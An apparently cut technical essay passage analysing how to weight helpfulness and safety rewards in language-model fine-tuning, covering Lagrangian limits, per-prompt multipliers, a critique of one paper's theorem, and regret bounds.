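Suppose that 0.4 and 1.6 are the true values of safety on the two prompts, perhaps because a bad answer about medicines can put someone in hospital and one about stains can only ruin a shirt. If the rates match these values, the stain answer is worth $0.96 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 1.04$ and the medicine answer $0.36 + 1.6 \times 0.8 = 1.64$, an average of 1.34. With a rate of 1 on both prompts, the answers are worth 0.95 and 1.55, an average of 1.25. No other constant rate gives a higher average, so prompt-conditioned weights do better here than any constant weights.

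The developers therefore disagree about whether a point of safety has the same value on every prompt, and the answer depends on what the scorer measures. If the safety score measured how much harm an answer would cause, an answer that ruined a shirt would lose far fewer points than one that put someone in the hospital, and one fixed weight would be enough. If it measures how careful the answer sounds, a point is worth more on the medicine question. A point for word count or stylistic variety seems unlikely to have the same value in a proof as in a short story.

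A developer can put this information in the scorer instead of the weights. If the scorer multiplies the safety score by 0.4 on the stain question and by 1.6 on the medicine question, then adding the result to helpfulness with equal weights gives the same training signal as the prompt-conditioned rates. The developer still needs a way to choose the multiplier for each prompt.

If the scorer makes mistakes, as it does on the poison exercise, the weights may need to vary by prompt even when the goal is only a high average reward. This can be true even if safety is worth the same on every prompt.

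### A limit on average harm

Developers often set a limit on harm instead of choosing a weight. They might require that no more than 1 per cent of answers be unsafe. The training algorithm then has to find a weight that satisfies the limit. The usual approach is to measure how far average harm exceeds the limit, multiply that by a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the objective. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the model is over the limit and lowers it while the model is under the limit.

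A limit on average harm has one multiplier, but a limit on every prompt has one multiplier per prompt. With $r(x,y)$ for helpfulness and $c(x,y)$ for harm, the training rewards are

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y) \quad\text{(average limit)}, \qquad r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,c(x,y) \quad\text{(limit on every prompt)}$$

Setting a limit on average reward is therefore a way to find constant weights. In the stain and medicine example, requiring average safety of at least 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* to steer a language model without retraining it. They estimate the single multiplier on a small set of calibration examples and use it to score candidate answers.

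*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies average limits to GRPO. The developer sets how often the model may fail each pass-or-fail check, such as whether a planned car journey stays on the road. After each batch, the method compares the failure rate with the limit and adjusts that check's multiplier. A softmax makes the multipliers and the weight on the main reward sum to one.

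The exchange rate still varies somewhat between prompts because Girgis and colleagues normalise each score separately, as in GDPO. Other things being equal, failing a check counts about 1.5 times as much when one of eight responses fails as when four do. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this normalisation doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

They normalise the scores separately because adding the raw scores first made the multipliers hard to control. Changing one multiplier also changed the standard deviation that divides every term. In a simple grid game with a 1 per cent limit on stepping in lava, adding the raw scores drove the failure rate close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the agent used more of the allowance and learned more reliably across five runs.

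In a driving test, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to plan a car's path while avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, and going in the right direction, each in 99 per cent of cases. On difficult real scenes, it stayed on the drivable area 92.8 per cent of the time, which was short of the target but better than the 78.9 per cent before reinforcement learning and the 76.5 per cent with fixed weights informed by the earlier model's behaviour. It also made less progress along the route than the model with fixed weights. The comparison shows that setting a limit can lead to better weights than an informed guess, but not that the moving multipliers beat the best constant weights.

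Results on school mathematics problems are similar. Girgis and colleagues set limits on wrong answers and formatting errors, and rewarded brevity. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.9 per cent for GDPO, with answers of almost the same length. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.7 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for GDPO, but its answers were twice as long, so some of that gain came from a different trade-off between accuracy and brevity.

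### A limit on every prompt

A limit on average cost allows very safe answers to make up for dangerous ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). They give an example with two answers that have costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero while giving an unsafe answer half the time. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer.

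To see how the multipliers differ, suppose that safety reduces helpfulness more on the medicine question, where the best helpfulness is now $1 - 2s^2$. The stain question is unchanged. The table compares requiring average safety to reach 0.5 with requiring safety to reach 0.5 on each prompt.

| Requirement | Multiplier (stain / medicine) | Safety (stain / medicine) | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
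| Average safety of 0.5 | 1.33 / 1.33 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Safety of 0.5 on each prompt | 1 / 2 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.63 |

Under the average limit, most of the safety comes from the stain question, where it requires giving up little helpfulness. The limit on each prompt raises the exchange rate on the medicine question from 1.33 to 2 and lowers average helpfulness somewhat. If every available answer to a calculus exercise were safe, the exercise's multiplier would be zero, as advocates of gates want for mathematics.

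But these multipliers measure how much the limit reduces helpfulness on a prompt, which may have little to do with how much safety matters there. If safety reduced helpfulness a lot on the stain question and only a little on the medicine question, the stain question would get the larger multiplier. The developer has to build their view of what matters into the limits, for example by setting a stricter one for medical questions.

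*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a separate multiplier for each training example. In its safety experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had to assign a refusal at least a set probability on every harmful prompt and at most a set probability on every harmless one. Within those limits, training kept the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. To set the limits, the developer has to know which prompts are harmful, so the method needs the same labels as a hard switch.

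The average violation among the worst 5 per cent of test cases was 0.09 with individual limits, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. In a separate search-ranking task, Hounie and colleagues found that tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty left the largest violations mostly unchanged. When all the methods refused every harmful prompt in the safety experiment, the model with individual limits lost 5 per cent of its win rate on ordinary instructions, and the others lost 9 per cent.

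The model with individual limits also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.19 compared with 0.38. Differences in thresholds, optimisation or generalisation must account for this improvement, not the stricter goal itself. Any policy that meets a limit on every prompt also meets it on average, so at the same threshold the best policy under the average limit must do at least as well on the training data. In the tool-calling experiment, the average limit gave a slightly better average objective (7.0 compared with 7.5, where lower is better), though the difference was within the reported variation.

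A separate multiplier for each training example is only practical if the examples come up repeatedly. Otherwise a network has to predict the multiplier. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) trained such a network for control problems such as emergency braking, where it takes the car's situation as input and outputs a penalty. A similar network that took a prompt as input would be a gate, but it would learn from violations of a limit rather than from human choices between answers.

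Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why these networks are difficult to train in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. A multiplier always lags behind the policy, so the penalty stays too low until the policy has become unsafe, then overshoots. A network's mistakes on one case also spread to similar cases. After an unsafe answer to the tablet question, for example, it might raise the safety weight on the poison exercise. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that reacts to violations immediately, and train the network towards calculated targets. They report steadier training, though on control tasks rather than language models.

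Some prompts may have no answer that satisfies the limit. The multiplier then keeps growing, and training may sacrifice everything else on a prompt it can't fix. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing a limit on every sample makes optimisation brittle, so it limits the average instead. Hounie and colleagues let training relax individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. With no relaxation, 96 per cent of responses on a safety test were harmless. The share fell to 77 and 60 per cent under two settings that penalised relaxation progressively less, while the model stayed closer to the helpful reference.

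As a compromise, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes making high-cost answers less likely than under the reference model. This restricts the whole distribution of costs, so a few very safe answers can't offset a dangerous one. However, it doesn't require a safe answer to any particular prompt.

### Enforcing the limit with one penalty

Peng and colleagues don't need a multiplier for each prompt. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization, penalises only the unsafe part of the cost:

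$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\max\{c(x,y), 0\}$$

The same penalty $\lambda$ applies to every prompt, but training scores safe responses only on helpfulness, so making them even safer doesn't change their score. It scores unsafe responses on both helpfulness and cost. $\lambda$ grows as long as unsafe responses remain, up to a maximum, and never falls.

In the example where raising safety reduces helpfulness more on the medicine question, a penalty of 2 for each point of safety below 0.5 brings both answers to a safety of exactly 0.5. An ordinary safety weight twice the helpfulness weight would also bring the medicine answer to 0.5, but it would push the stain answer to 1, where its helpfulness is zero. A fixed rule with a threshold can therefore have the same effect as two different multipliers, provided that the penalty is at least as large as the larger multiplier. With a penalty of 1.5, the medicine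 answer reaches only 0.375.

The threshold has to mean the same thing on every prompt, but the level of an ordinary reward model's scores is arbitrary. Peng and colleagues use a cost model trained on both comparisons and labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. The labels fix the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero. If the model misplaces that boundary on the poison exercise, the penalty will still discourage the worked solution.

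They compared their method with Safe RLHF, which limits average cost. When training started from Alpaca-7B, 96.1 per cent of responses were safe with the single penalty and 90.6 per cent with Safe RLHF. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 91.5 and 76.7 per cent. These scores came from the same cost model used in training, but GPT-4 also rated the penalty method's responses safe more often (72.0 per cent compared with 51.2 for Alpaca-7B).

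The penalty method also had higher average helpfulness and lower average cost than Safe RLHF with both models. A policy that was optimal for the averages couldn't be worse on both, so Safe RLHF training must have fallen short of the optimum. The results are good evidence for the penalty method, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the stricter limit and how much from better optimisation.

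### Which measures can register a benefit

The table uses the original example, where helpfulness is $1 - s^2$ on both prompts and the true values of safety are 0.4 and 1.6. The last column shows a gate that has learned the two values the wrong way round.

| Measure | Rate of 1 on both | 0.4 for stain, 1.6 for medicine | 1.6 for stain, 0.4 for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
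| Average safety | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest safety on either prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness on the stain question | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Safety on the medicine question | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average value at the true rates | 1.25 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| Average value at the rates used in training | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

Judged by average helpfulness and average safety, the correct gate looks worse than fixed weights and no different from the reversed gate. The same is true if the averages are combined in any fixed weighted sum or plotted against each other as a Pareto front. In practice, a gate can still beat fixed weights on these measures if the fixed weights were badly chosen, the scorers were inaccurate or the baseline was poorly trained, but that doesn't show that different prompts need different trade-offs.

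The lowest safety score also penalises the correct gate, because a careless answer about stains counts as much as one about medicines. A worst-case measure can favour prompt-conditioned weights when the developer wants the same minimum on every prompt, or when each prompt has its own minimum.

Reporting results by type of prompt can show the benefit of prompt-conditioned weights. Hounie and colleagues do this by measuring refusals on harmful prompts and answer quality on ordinary instructions. Choosing the categories involves a judgement about where safety matters, so the developer should choose them before seeing the results.

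Asking people which complete answer they prefer can also show the gate's advantage. A labeller who weights safety at 0.4 on one prompt and 1.6 on the other would prefer the correct gate's answer on both. If labellers judged helpfulness and safety separately, the gate would win on one prompt and lose on the other for each criterion, and the result would be a tie. The advantage may also be hard to detect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.09 means that labellers choose the better answer only 52 per cent of the time, so a test would need roughly 2,000 comparisons to distinguish that rate from chance.

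A weighted score works only if the weights don't come from the gate. When scored with the rates used in its own training, even the reversed gate gets 1.34 and beats the constants. A rubric written independently for each prompt avoids this circularity, as long as its author judges the prompt soundly.

The share of unsafe answers falls between these cases. It detects safety compensation, but it is still an average of a score that is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The equal-exchange-rate argument therefore applies to it, and a fixed weight on that score is the natural baseline for any method said to reduce this share. Peng and colleagues' main comparison does not include this baseline.

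## What the theory proves about adaptive weights

Even if each prompt has its own right weights, a gate has to estimate them, and a bad estimate can do worse than well-chosen fixed weights. Liu and colleagues, who designed the Preference Orchestrator, present a theorem as proof that their adapter's weights are better than fixed ones, but the proof fails. A sound comparison is possible, and its result depends on how large the gate's errors are relative to the differences between prompts.

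### The Preference Orchestrator's theorem

Theorem 5.1 is about the alignment gap, averaged over prompts. Let $w^*(x)$ be the right weights for prompt $x$, $w_{\text{fixed}}$ the fixed weights, and $N$ the number of examples in the adapter's training set. Liu and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{fixed}}) \ \ge\ \frac{\mu L_r^2}{2\beta^2 L_\pi^2}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\|w^*(x)-w_{\text{fixed}}\|^2$$

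$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{adapt}}) \ \ge\ \frac{\mu L_r^2\, C^2}{2\beta^2 L_\pi^2}\ O\!\Big(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}\Big)$$

The constants come from four assumptions, the last of which appears only in the proof:

- Moving the weights by some distance changes the weighted reward by at least $L_r$ times that distance.
- The KL-regularised objective is strongly concave, which means that moving away from the best policy lowers it by at least $\mu/2$ times the squared distance.
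- The objective never falls below a positive number $C$.
- Every response has a probability of at least $c$, and $L_\pi = 1/c$.

The proof starts with one prompt and a policy trained on arbitrary weights $w$. By strong concavity, the gap is at least $\mu/2$ times the squared distance between this policy and the ideal one. Since no probability is below $c$, that distance is at least $c$ times the distance between their log-probabilities. The closed-form optimum converts log-probabilities into weighted rewards divided by $\beta$, and the first assumption converts rewards into weights. The gap on the prompt is therefore at least the squared distance between $w$ and $w^*(x)$, multiplied by the fraction in the theorem's first line. Averaging over prompts with $w = w_{\text{fixed}}$ gives that first line. For the second line, Liu and colleagues set $w$ to the adapter's output and cite a learning-theory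 result that the adapter's average squared error shrinks in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)/N$.

### Why the adapter could still be worse

Both lines of the theorem give only a lower bound on the gap. Suppose that bound is 0.02 for fixed weights and 0.001 for the adapter. Gaps of 0.03 for fixed weights and 0.3 for the adapter would satisfy both lines, even though the adapter's gap is ten times as large. More training data moves the adapter's lower bound towards zero, but the gap can never be negative, so a lower bound of zero rules nothing out. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the adapter's gap approaches zero as $N$ grows. To show that the adapter has the smaller gap, they would need an upper bound on its gap that is below the lower bound for fixed weights.

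The second line is not even a valid lower bound on the gap, because the result from learning theory is an upper bound on the adapter's error. If the gap is at least twice the error, and the error is at most 0.01, both can still be zero.

The first line is false in some cases, because the proof omits the normalising constant $Z(x)$ when it compares log-probabilities. Take a prompt with two possible answers that both score 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Moving from equal weights to 0.8 and 0.2 raises both weighted scores from 0.60 to 0.78. Because both scores rise equally, the optimal policy doesn't change and the gap is zero. But if the reference model gives each answer half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, all the assumptions hold and the theorem implies a gap of at least 0.08.

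The assumption about probabilities makes the bound nearly worthless in any case. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-450}$. The bound contains the square of that probability, so the minimum loss that Liu and colleagues derive for fixed weights is indistinguishable from zero, although they describe the loss as persistent.

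The first assumption fails when rewards are redundant. If two reward models always agree, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the weighted reward, so $L_r$ must be zero and the bound vanishes. Liu and colleagues' three-objective summarisation task may come close to this case, because it uses two models of human preference between summaries that were trained on different datasets but probably agree much of the time.

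The constant $C$ is out of place too. Adding 10 to every reward raises $C$ by 10 and leaves every policy as it was, yet $C$ appears in the adapter's bound. In the same summarisation experiments, the average faithfulness score was negative for every method, so the assumption fails there unless someone shifts the scores first. (The proof also has the strong-concavity inequality the wrong way round, but that is easy to repair.)

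Finally, the theorem applies to any fixed weights, but Liu and colleagues interpret it as showing the limits of uniform ones. Suppose there are two objectives, and the right safety weights on two equally common prompts are 0.7 and 0.9. The uniform safety weight of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.10, while a fixed weight of 0.8 has an error of 0.01. A better fixed weight would therefore remove nine tenths of the error without adapting to the prompt.

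### A comparison that holds

The following comparison is the author's own derivation, apart from the published results it names. It assumes a KL penalty and a policy that can take any form on each prompt. The exact loss from training with weights $w$ when $w^*$ is right is then the gap given earlier, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_{w^*})$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, derive the same formula for a single reward. Substituting the closed-form policies gives

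$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_{w^*}\big) = \log Z(w^*) - \log Z(w) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,(w^*-w)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r]$$

where $r$ is the reward vector. The normalising constant, which Theorem 5.1 leaves out, now does most of the work. The first derivatives of $\log Z$ with respect to the weights are the average rewards divided by $\beta$, and the second derivatives are the covariances of the rewards divided by $\beta^2$. The first-order terms cancel, so for small errors

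$$\text{Gap}(\pi_w,x) \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(w-w^*)^{\top}\,\Sigma(x)\,(w-w^*)$$

Here $\Sigma(x)$ is the covariance matrix of the rewards across the model's possible responses to that prompt. The loss is therefore the variance of the mistake in the weighted score, divided by $2\beta$. The loss is zero if the mistake adds the same amount to every response's score or only moves weight between two identical rewards, so this formula handles both cases where the theorem fails.

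Zhao and colleagues prove a closely related result that applies to any error in a reward function and, unlike Theorem 5.1, gives an upper bound on the loss. The loss is at most the within-prompt variance of the error divided by $\beta$, with the variance taken under a policy between the trained and ideal ones. The equality printed in their lemma omits a factor that appears in the proof and is about one half for small errors, but the upper bound still holds.

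We can check the approximation on the tablet question, with $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights as the correct ones. Training with weights of 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.45 for safety loses 0.0018, and the approximation gives 0.0015. Training with 0.8 and 0.2 loses 0.081, but the approximation gives only 0.054.

With two objectives, the only free choice is the safety weight, and the loss on a prompt is about $v(x)\,(w-w^*(x))^2/2\beta$, where $v(x)$ is the variance of the safety score minus the helpfulness score. Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $v$ is 0.12 if their correlation is −0.5, so that safer answers tend to be less helpful, and 0.04 if it is 0.5. The same error in the safety weight therefore causes three times as much loss when the objectives conflict.

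### The break-even error

The best constant is the average of the right weights, with each prompt counted in proportion to $v(x)$:

$$\bar w = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[v(x)\,w^*(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_x[v(x)]}$$

A gate that outputs $\hat w(x)$ does better than this constant when

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[v(x)\,(\hat w(x)-w^*(x))^2\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[v(x)\,(\bar w-w^*(x))^2\big]$$

A gate can beat the best constant weights only if its errors are smaller than the spread of the right weights around that constant. If the right weights are the same on every prompt, the spread is zero and a gate can at best match the constant weights.

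For example, suppose that two equally common prompts have right safety weights of 0.1 and 0.8. If $v$ is the same for both, the best constant is 0.45, which is off by 0.35 on each. A gate therefore beats the constant if its root-mean-square error, weighted by $v$, is below 0.35. This standard is lenient, since a gate that gave the first prompt a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.5 would meet it, with an error of 0.3 on each.

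Now suppose that $v$ is nine times as large on the second prompt as on the first, with its total unchanged. The best constant moves to 0.73, close to the right weight for the second prompt, where errors now add more to the loss. Its loss falls by 64 per cent, and the break-even error falls to 0.21. A gate that is exact on the second prompt can be off by up to 0.66 on the first and still have a lower loss than the constant, but the limit is only 0.22 on the second prompt if the gate is exact on the first.

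The table adds a third case, in which most prompts need the lower weight, and shows how much easier it is to beat equal weights.

| Prompts | Best constant safety weight | Break-even error against best constant | Break-even error against equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common, same $v$ | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Equally common, $v$ in the ratio 1 to 9 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 95% need 0.1 and 5% need 0.8, same $v$ | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

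A gate with a typical error of 0.25 would beat equal weights in all three cases, but it would beat the best constant only in the first.

A developer can combine the gate with the best constant. Suppose the gate's errors are unrelated to the right weights and exactly as large as the break-even error, so that the gate and the constant have the same loss. Averaging their outputs then halves the loss, because the gate still contains some information about the prompt. A noisier gate should get a smaller share of the average, but it can still be useful even if its loss on its own is higher than the constant's.

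The condition also holds when scorers are faulty, as long as their errors are small. If the true value of a response isn't exactly a weighted sum of its scores, the right weights for a prompt are the ones that best fit the true values across its responses. The error left over from this fit adds the same loss to a gate as to a constant. This definition of the right weights covers the poison exercise, where they differ because of the scorer's mistake.

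### When errors are large or the penalty is weak

As $\beta$ shrinks, the factor $1/2\beta$ in the approximation grows, but the variance shrinks because the model's output concentrates on a single answer. A weaker penalty therefore does not always increase the harm from wrong weights. When $\beta$ is small, the harm depends on whether the wrong weights lead to a different answer.

Suppose the right weights for the tablet question are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, and $\beta$ is only 0.01. A model trained with equal weights gives the careful answer almost every time, as the ideal model does, and loses almost nothing. A model trained with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety nearly always gives the bare number and loses 0.33, because the preferred answer changes when the safety weight falls below one third.

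*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) generalises the second case. If two sets of weights favour different responses and the penalty is weak enough, a model trained on the first set is strictly worse under the second set than a system that selects responses with the second set afterwards. The first condition is essential because where a wide range of weights favours the same response, as for the calculus exercise and the tablet question in their original form, a gate can be more accurate than a constant and gain almost nothing from the extra accuracy.

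### One network for every prompt

A real language model can't adjust its behaviour on each prompt independently. The average loss still equals $\beta$ times the average KL divergence from the trained policy to the ideal one, because this exact formula applies to any policy. But a limited network may not reach the closed-form optimum for its training weights, and both the approximation and the break-even condition depend on that optimum.

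If the gate's weights are exactly right and training finds the best policy the network can represent, prompt-conditioned weights still can't do worse than constant weights, because training then maximises the same quantity that the gap measures. But the advantage can disappear if the network can't tell the two prompts in the example apart. If both prompts have the same two possible answers, one scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety and the other the reverse, the network has to give the safe answer equally often on both. Only the average safety weight, 0.45, then affects the objective, so training with 0.1 and 0.8 produces the same model as training with 0.45 on both prompts.

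This extreme is unlikely when the language model is far larger than the gate. A milder form is plausible, in which making the model more careful on medical questions also makes it somewhat more careful on questions about stains. The model would then not learn some of the distinctions the gate makes between prompts.

Weights can also change how much each prompt influences the shared parameters relative to other prompts. Under PPO, moving all the weight on a prompt from a reward with a standard deviation of 0.05 to one with 0.2 makes the reward differences between its responses four times as large, which increases that prompt's influence on the update. A gain from a gate might come from this change in relative influence rather than from better trade-offs. GRPO removes most of the effect by dividing by the standard deviation.

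### Published bounds for changing weights

A few other papers prove that ignoring context can do harm. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) consider two answers that each keep the same scores across two contexts. They prove that if a hard constraint such as privacy applies in only one context and reverses the correct ranking, no constant weighted sum of the scores can rank the answers correctly in both. They attribute this to missing information rather than badly chosen weights, and accept that a weighted sum can work if its inputs include the relevant facts about the context. Their proof includes no estimate of how often this happens or how much harm it does. It also doesn't cover contexts with different scores, where one set of weights may be enough.

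Research on bandit problems quantifies the losses. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees the result only for the option it chose. Its regret is the total value it loses compared with always making the best choice. The average loss per round shrinks to zero if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, but not if regret grows in proportion to $T$.

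Cao, Shi and Shroff (2025), in *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization*, use the example of recommending restaurants to users who differ in how much they care about taste and price. They prove that if at least two options are on the Pareto front, any algorithm that ignores users' preferences has regret proportional to $T$, the number of choices, for some users. If users reveal their weights after each choice, the regret of the paper's algorithm grows only like $\log T$, and errors in estimating the weights add only a constant. If users give only an overall rating along with the individual scores, the algorithm sometimes has to choose an option to learn about the weights, and regret grows roughly like $D\sqrt{T}$, where $D$ is the number of objectives.

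This result doesn't support adaptive weights, because the algorithm learns the best constant weights for one user. The user's weights in this model vary at random around a fixed average, and Cao and colleagues measure regret against the single option that is best for that average. The algorithms that theirs beats ignore the user's weights entirely, so they correspond to untuned constants.

*Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) extends the setting to many users, each with a different unknown average, and compares the learner with the best option for each user. If each "user" stood for a category of prompt, such as medical questions, the averages would form a table of weights with one row per category. That is closer to a gate, but the framework assumes that the correct row is already known.

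The weights in Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, can change completely from one attempt at a task to the next, and an adversary may choose them. They compare the learner with the best policy for each new set of weights, and prove that its regret over $K$ attempts is at most about

$$\sqrt{\min\{d,S\}\,H^2\,S\,A\,K}$$

where $d$ is the number of objectives, $S$ the number of situations the learner can be in, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an attempt. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With four objectives and at least four situations, the regret bound is twice the one for a single objective. In a simulation, the best single policy in hindsight had regret proportional to $K$. These are encouraging results for user-specified weights, because the learner sees the weights before it acts. Wu and colleagues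 don't consider a learner that has to infer them.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) contains a regret analysis for fine-tuning on several rewards with weights that change between training iterations but not between prompts.

There doesn't seem to be a published regret bound specifically for weights that a network infers from the prompt. A more general result can fill part of the gap. If the right weights are a function $g$ of the prompt, then

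$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

is an ordinary reward function, and bounds for learning one reward function from human comparisons apply to it. Zhao and colleagues prove such a bound for a procedure with two stages. The developer first collects comparisons between responses from the reference model, fits a reward function and computes the best policy for it. The developer then collects comparisons between that policy's responses and fits the reward function again to all the data. To bring the gap down to a small $\epsilon$, the second stage needs a number of comparisons proportional to

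$$\frac{\log \mathcal{N}}{\beta\,\epsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is roughly the number of noticeably different reward functions that the developer is choosing between. Halving the target gap doubles the data required, whereas earlier analyses implied that it would quadruple. The first stage needs more data if the reference model's responses cover the possibilities poorly. The requirement for both stages also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

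The $\log\mathcal{N}$ term grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters. With ten objectives, constant weights have nine free parameters, while the simple linear gate described earlier has about 41,000, so the guarantee for the gate requires about 4,500 times as many comparisons. A gate may need far fewer in practice, since the hidden states it takes as input already separate medical questions from mathematics. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a regret bound for continuous learning that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but this bound also increases with the size of the class of reward functions.

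If a gate's loss falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, then the $n$ it needs to beat the best constant weights is inversely proportional to the loss under those weights. In the example with variances in the ratio 1 to 9, that loss was 64 per cent smaller, so the gate would need about 2.8 times as many comparisons to catch up.

These bounds require the true reward function to be among the candidates and the comparisons to follow the Bradley-Terry model for that function. A gate like ArmoRM's, which learns from comparisons, might come close to meeting those conditions. The Orchestrator's adapter instead learns from targets given by a softmax of reward-model scores. More data will bring its output closer to the weights that best fit those targets, but its alignment gap will approach zero only if those are the right weights.

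## Whether the right weights can be learned from preference data

Liu and colleagues compute the Orchestrator's target weights by applying a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 to the preferred response's scores. If that response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, the target weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

Suppose we add 0.3 to the safety score of every response to the same prompt. Any weighted sum still ranks the responses in the same order, and the best policy for any given weights stays the same. But the preferred response now scores 0.9 and 1.0, so its target weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The adapter would learn to give safety the most weight on this prompt, although the prompt and responses have not changed.

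Training a reward model on preference pairs does not determine such shifts, and Liu and colleagues use such models in one of their experiments. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that any non-linear transformation of such a reward is sensitive to the shift. This applies to a softmax, which is non-linear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly warns that safety gating needs an extra calibration step to turn these scores into probabilities.

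A trained network gives each prompt some reward level, but that level depends partly on the network's starting parameters and on what it learned from other prompts. If the resulting shift were the same for every prompt, the developer could remove it by subtracting each reward's mean. A shift that varies between prompts would remain, and the adapter would learn it as if it were a pattern in what people want.

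### High scores and important objectives

Even with meaningful levels, a response can score highly on an objective that had nothing to do with why people preferred it. The table adds two invented prompts to the tablet question and the poison exercise. One asks which cleaning products are safe to combine, and the scorer gives even good answers on this topic middling safety scores. The other is an essay question to which every answer is perfectly safe. Each pair of scores lists helpfulness first.

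| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Target safety weight | Safety weights that rank the preferred answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.95 | Above 0.33 |
| Poison exercise | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 1.0 | 0.002 | Below 0.30 |
| Cleaning products | 0.9 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 0.05 | Above 0.17 |
| Essay | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.88 | Any below 1 |

The targets work for the first two prompts. On the cleaning question, they give the rejected answer a weighted score of 0.96 and the preferred one 0.89, so training would push the model towards the rejected answer. On the essay question, they put most of the weight on safety, although the answers don't differ in safety. Helpfulness gets a weight of only 0.12, which weakens its effect on training as much as a KL penalty eight times as strong would. If risky topics generally get lower safety scores, the method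 gives safety too little weight on those topics and too much on harmless ones.

A preferred answer's score is the average of the two answers' scores plus half the difference between them (preferred minus rejected). Only this difference can show what the labeller responded to, but the softmax mixes it with the average, which depends on the topic and the scorer.

The prompt can account for much or very little of the variation in human ratings, depending on the attribute. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of responses that people rated on five attributes, differences between prompts account for 64 per cent of the variation in complexity ratings but only 2 per cent for helpfulness. The complexity ratings of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.65, compared with −0.08 for helpfulness. A high complexity rating is therefore some evidence about the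 prompt, whereas a high helpfulness rating is evidence almost entirely about the response. However, when one response to a prompt has a high complexity rating, the rejected response usually does too.

Liu and colleagues' rationale, that a preferred response strikes the balance the prompt called for, would be reasonable if preferred responses were close to the best possible ones. In the earlier example with $1 - s^2$ points of helpfulness at safety level $s$, the right safety weights were 0.29 for the stain question and 0.62 for the medicine question. The best answers score 0.96 and 0.2 on the first, and 0.36 and 0.8 on the second. A softmax at a temperature of 0.9 turns those scores into safety weights of 0.30 and 0.62, which is almost exactly right. (At 0.1, the weights are 0.0005 and 0.99.)

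The agreement depends on both prompts offering the same trade-off. If safety reduced helpfulness twice as fast on the medicine question, the best answer would score 0.68 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and the same softmax would give safety a weight of 0.42, although the right weight would still be 0.62. Most preferred responses are also only the better of two that a model produced. The method could still work as a rough guide if scores were comparable across prompts, the responses were good, the trade-offs were similar and someone tuned the temperature.

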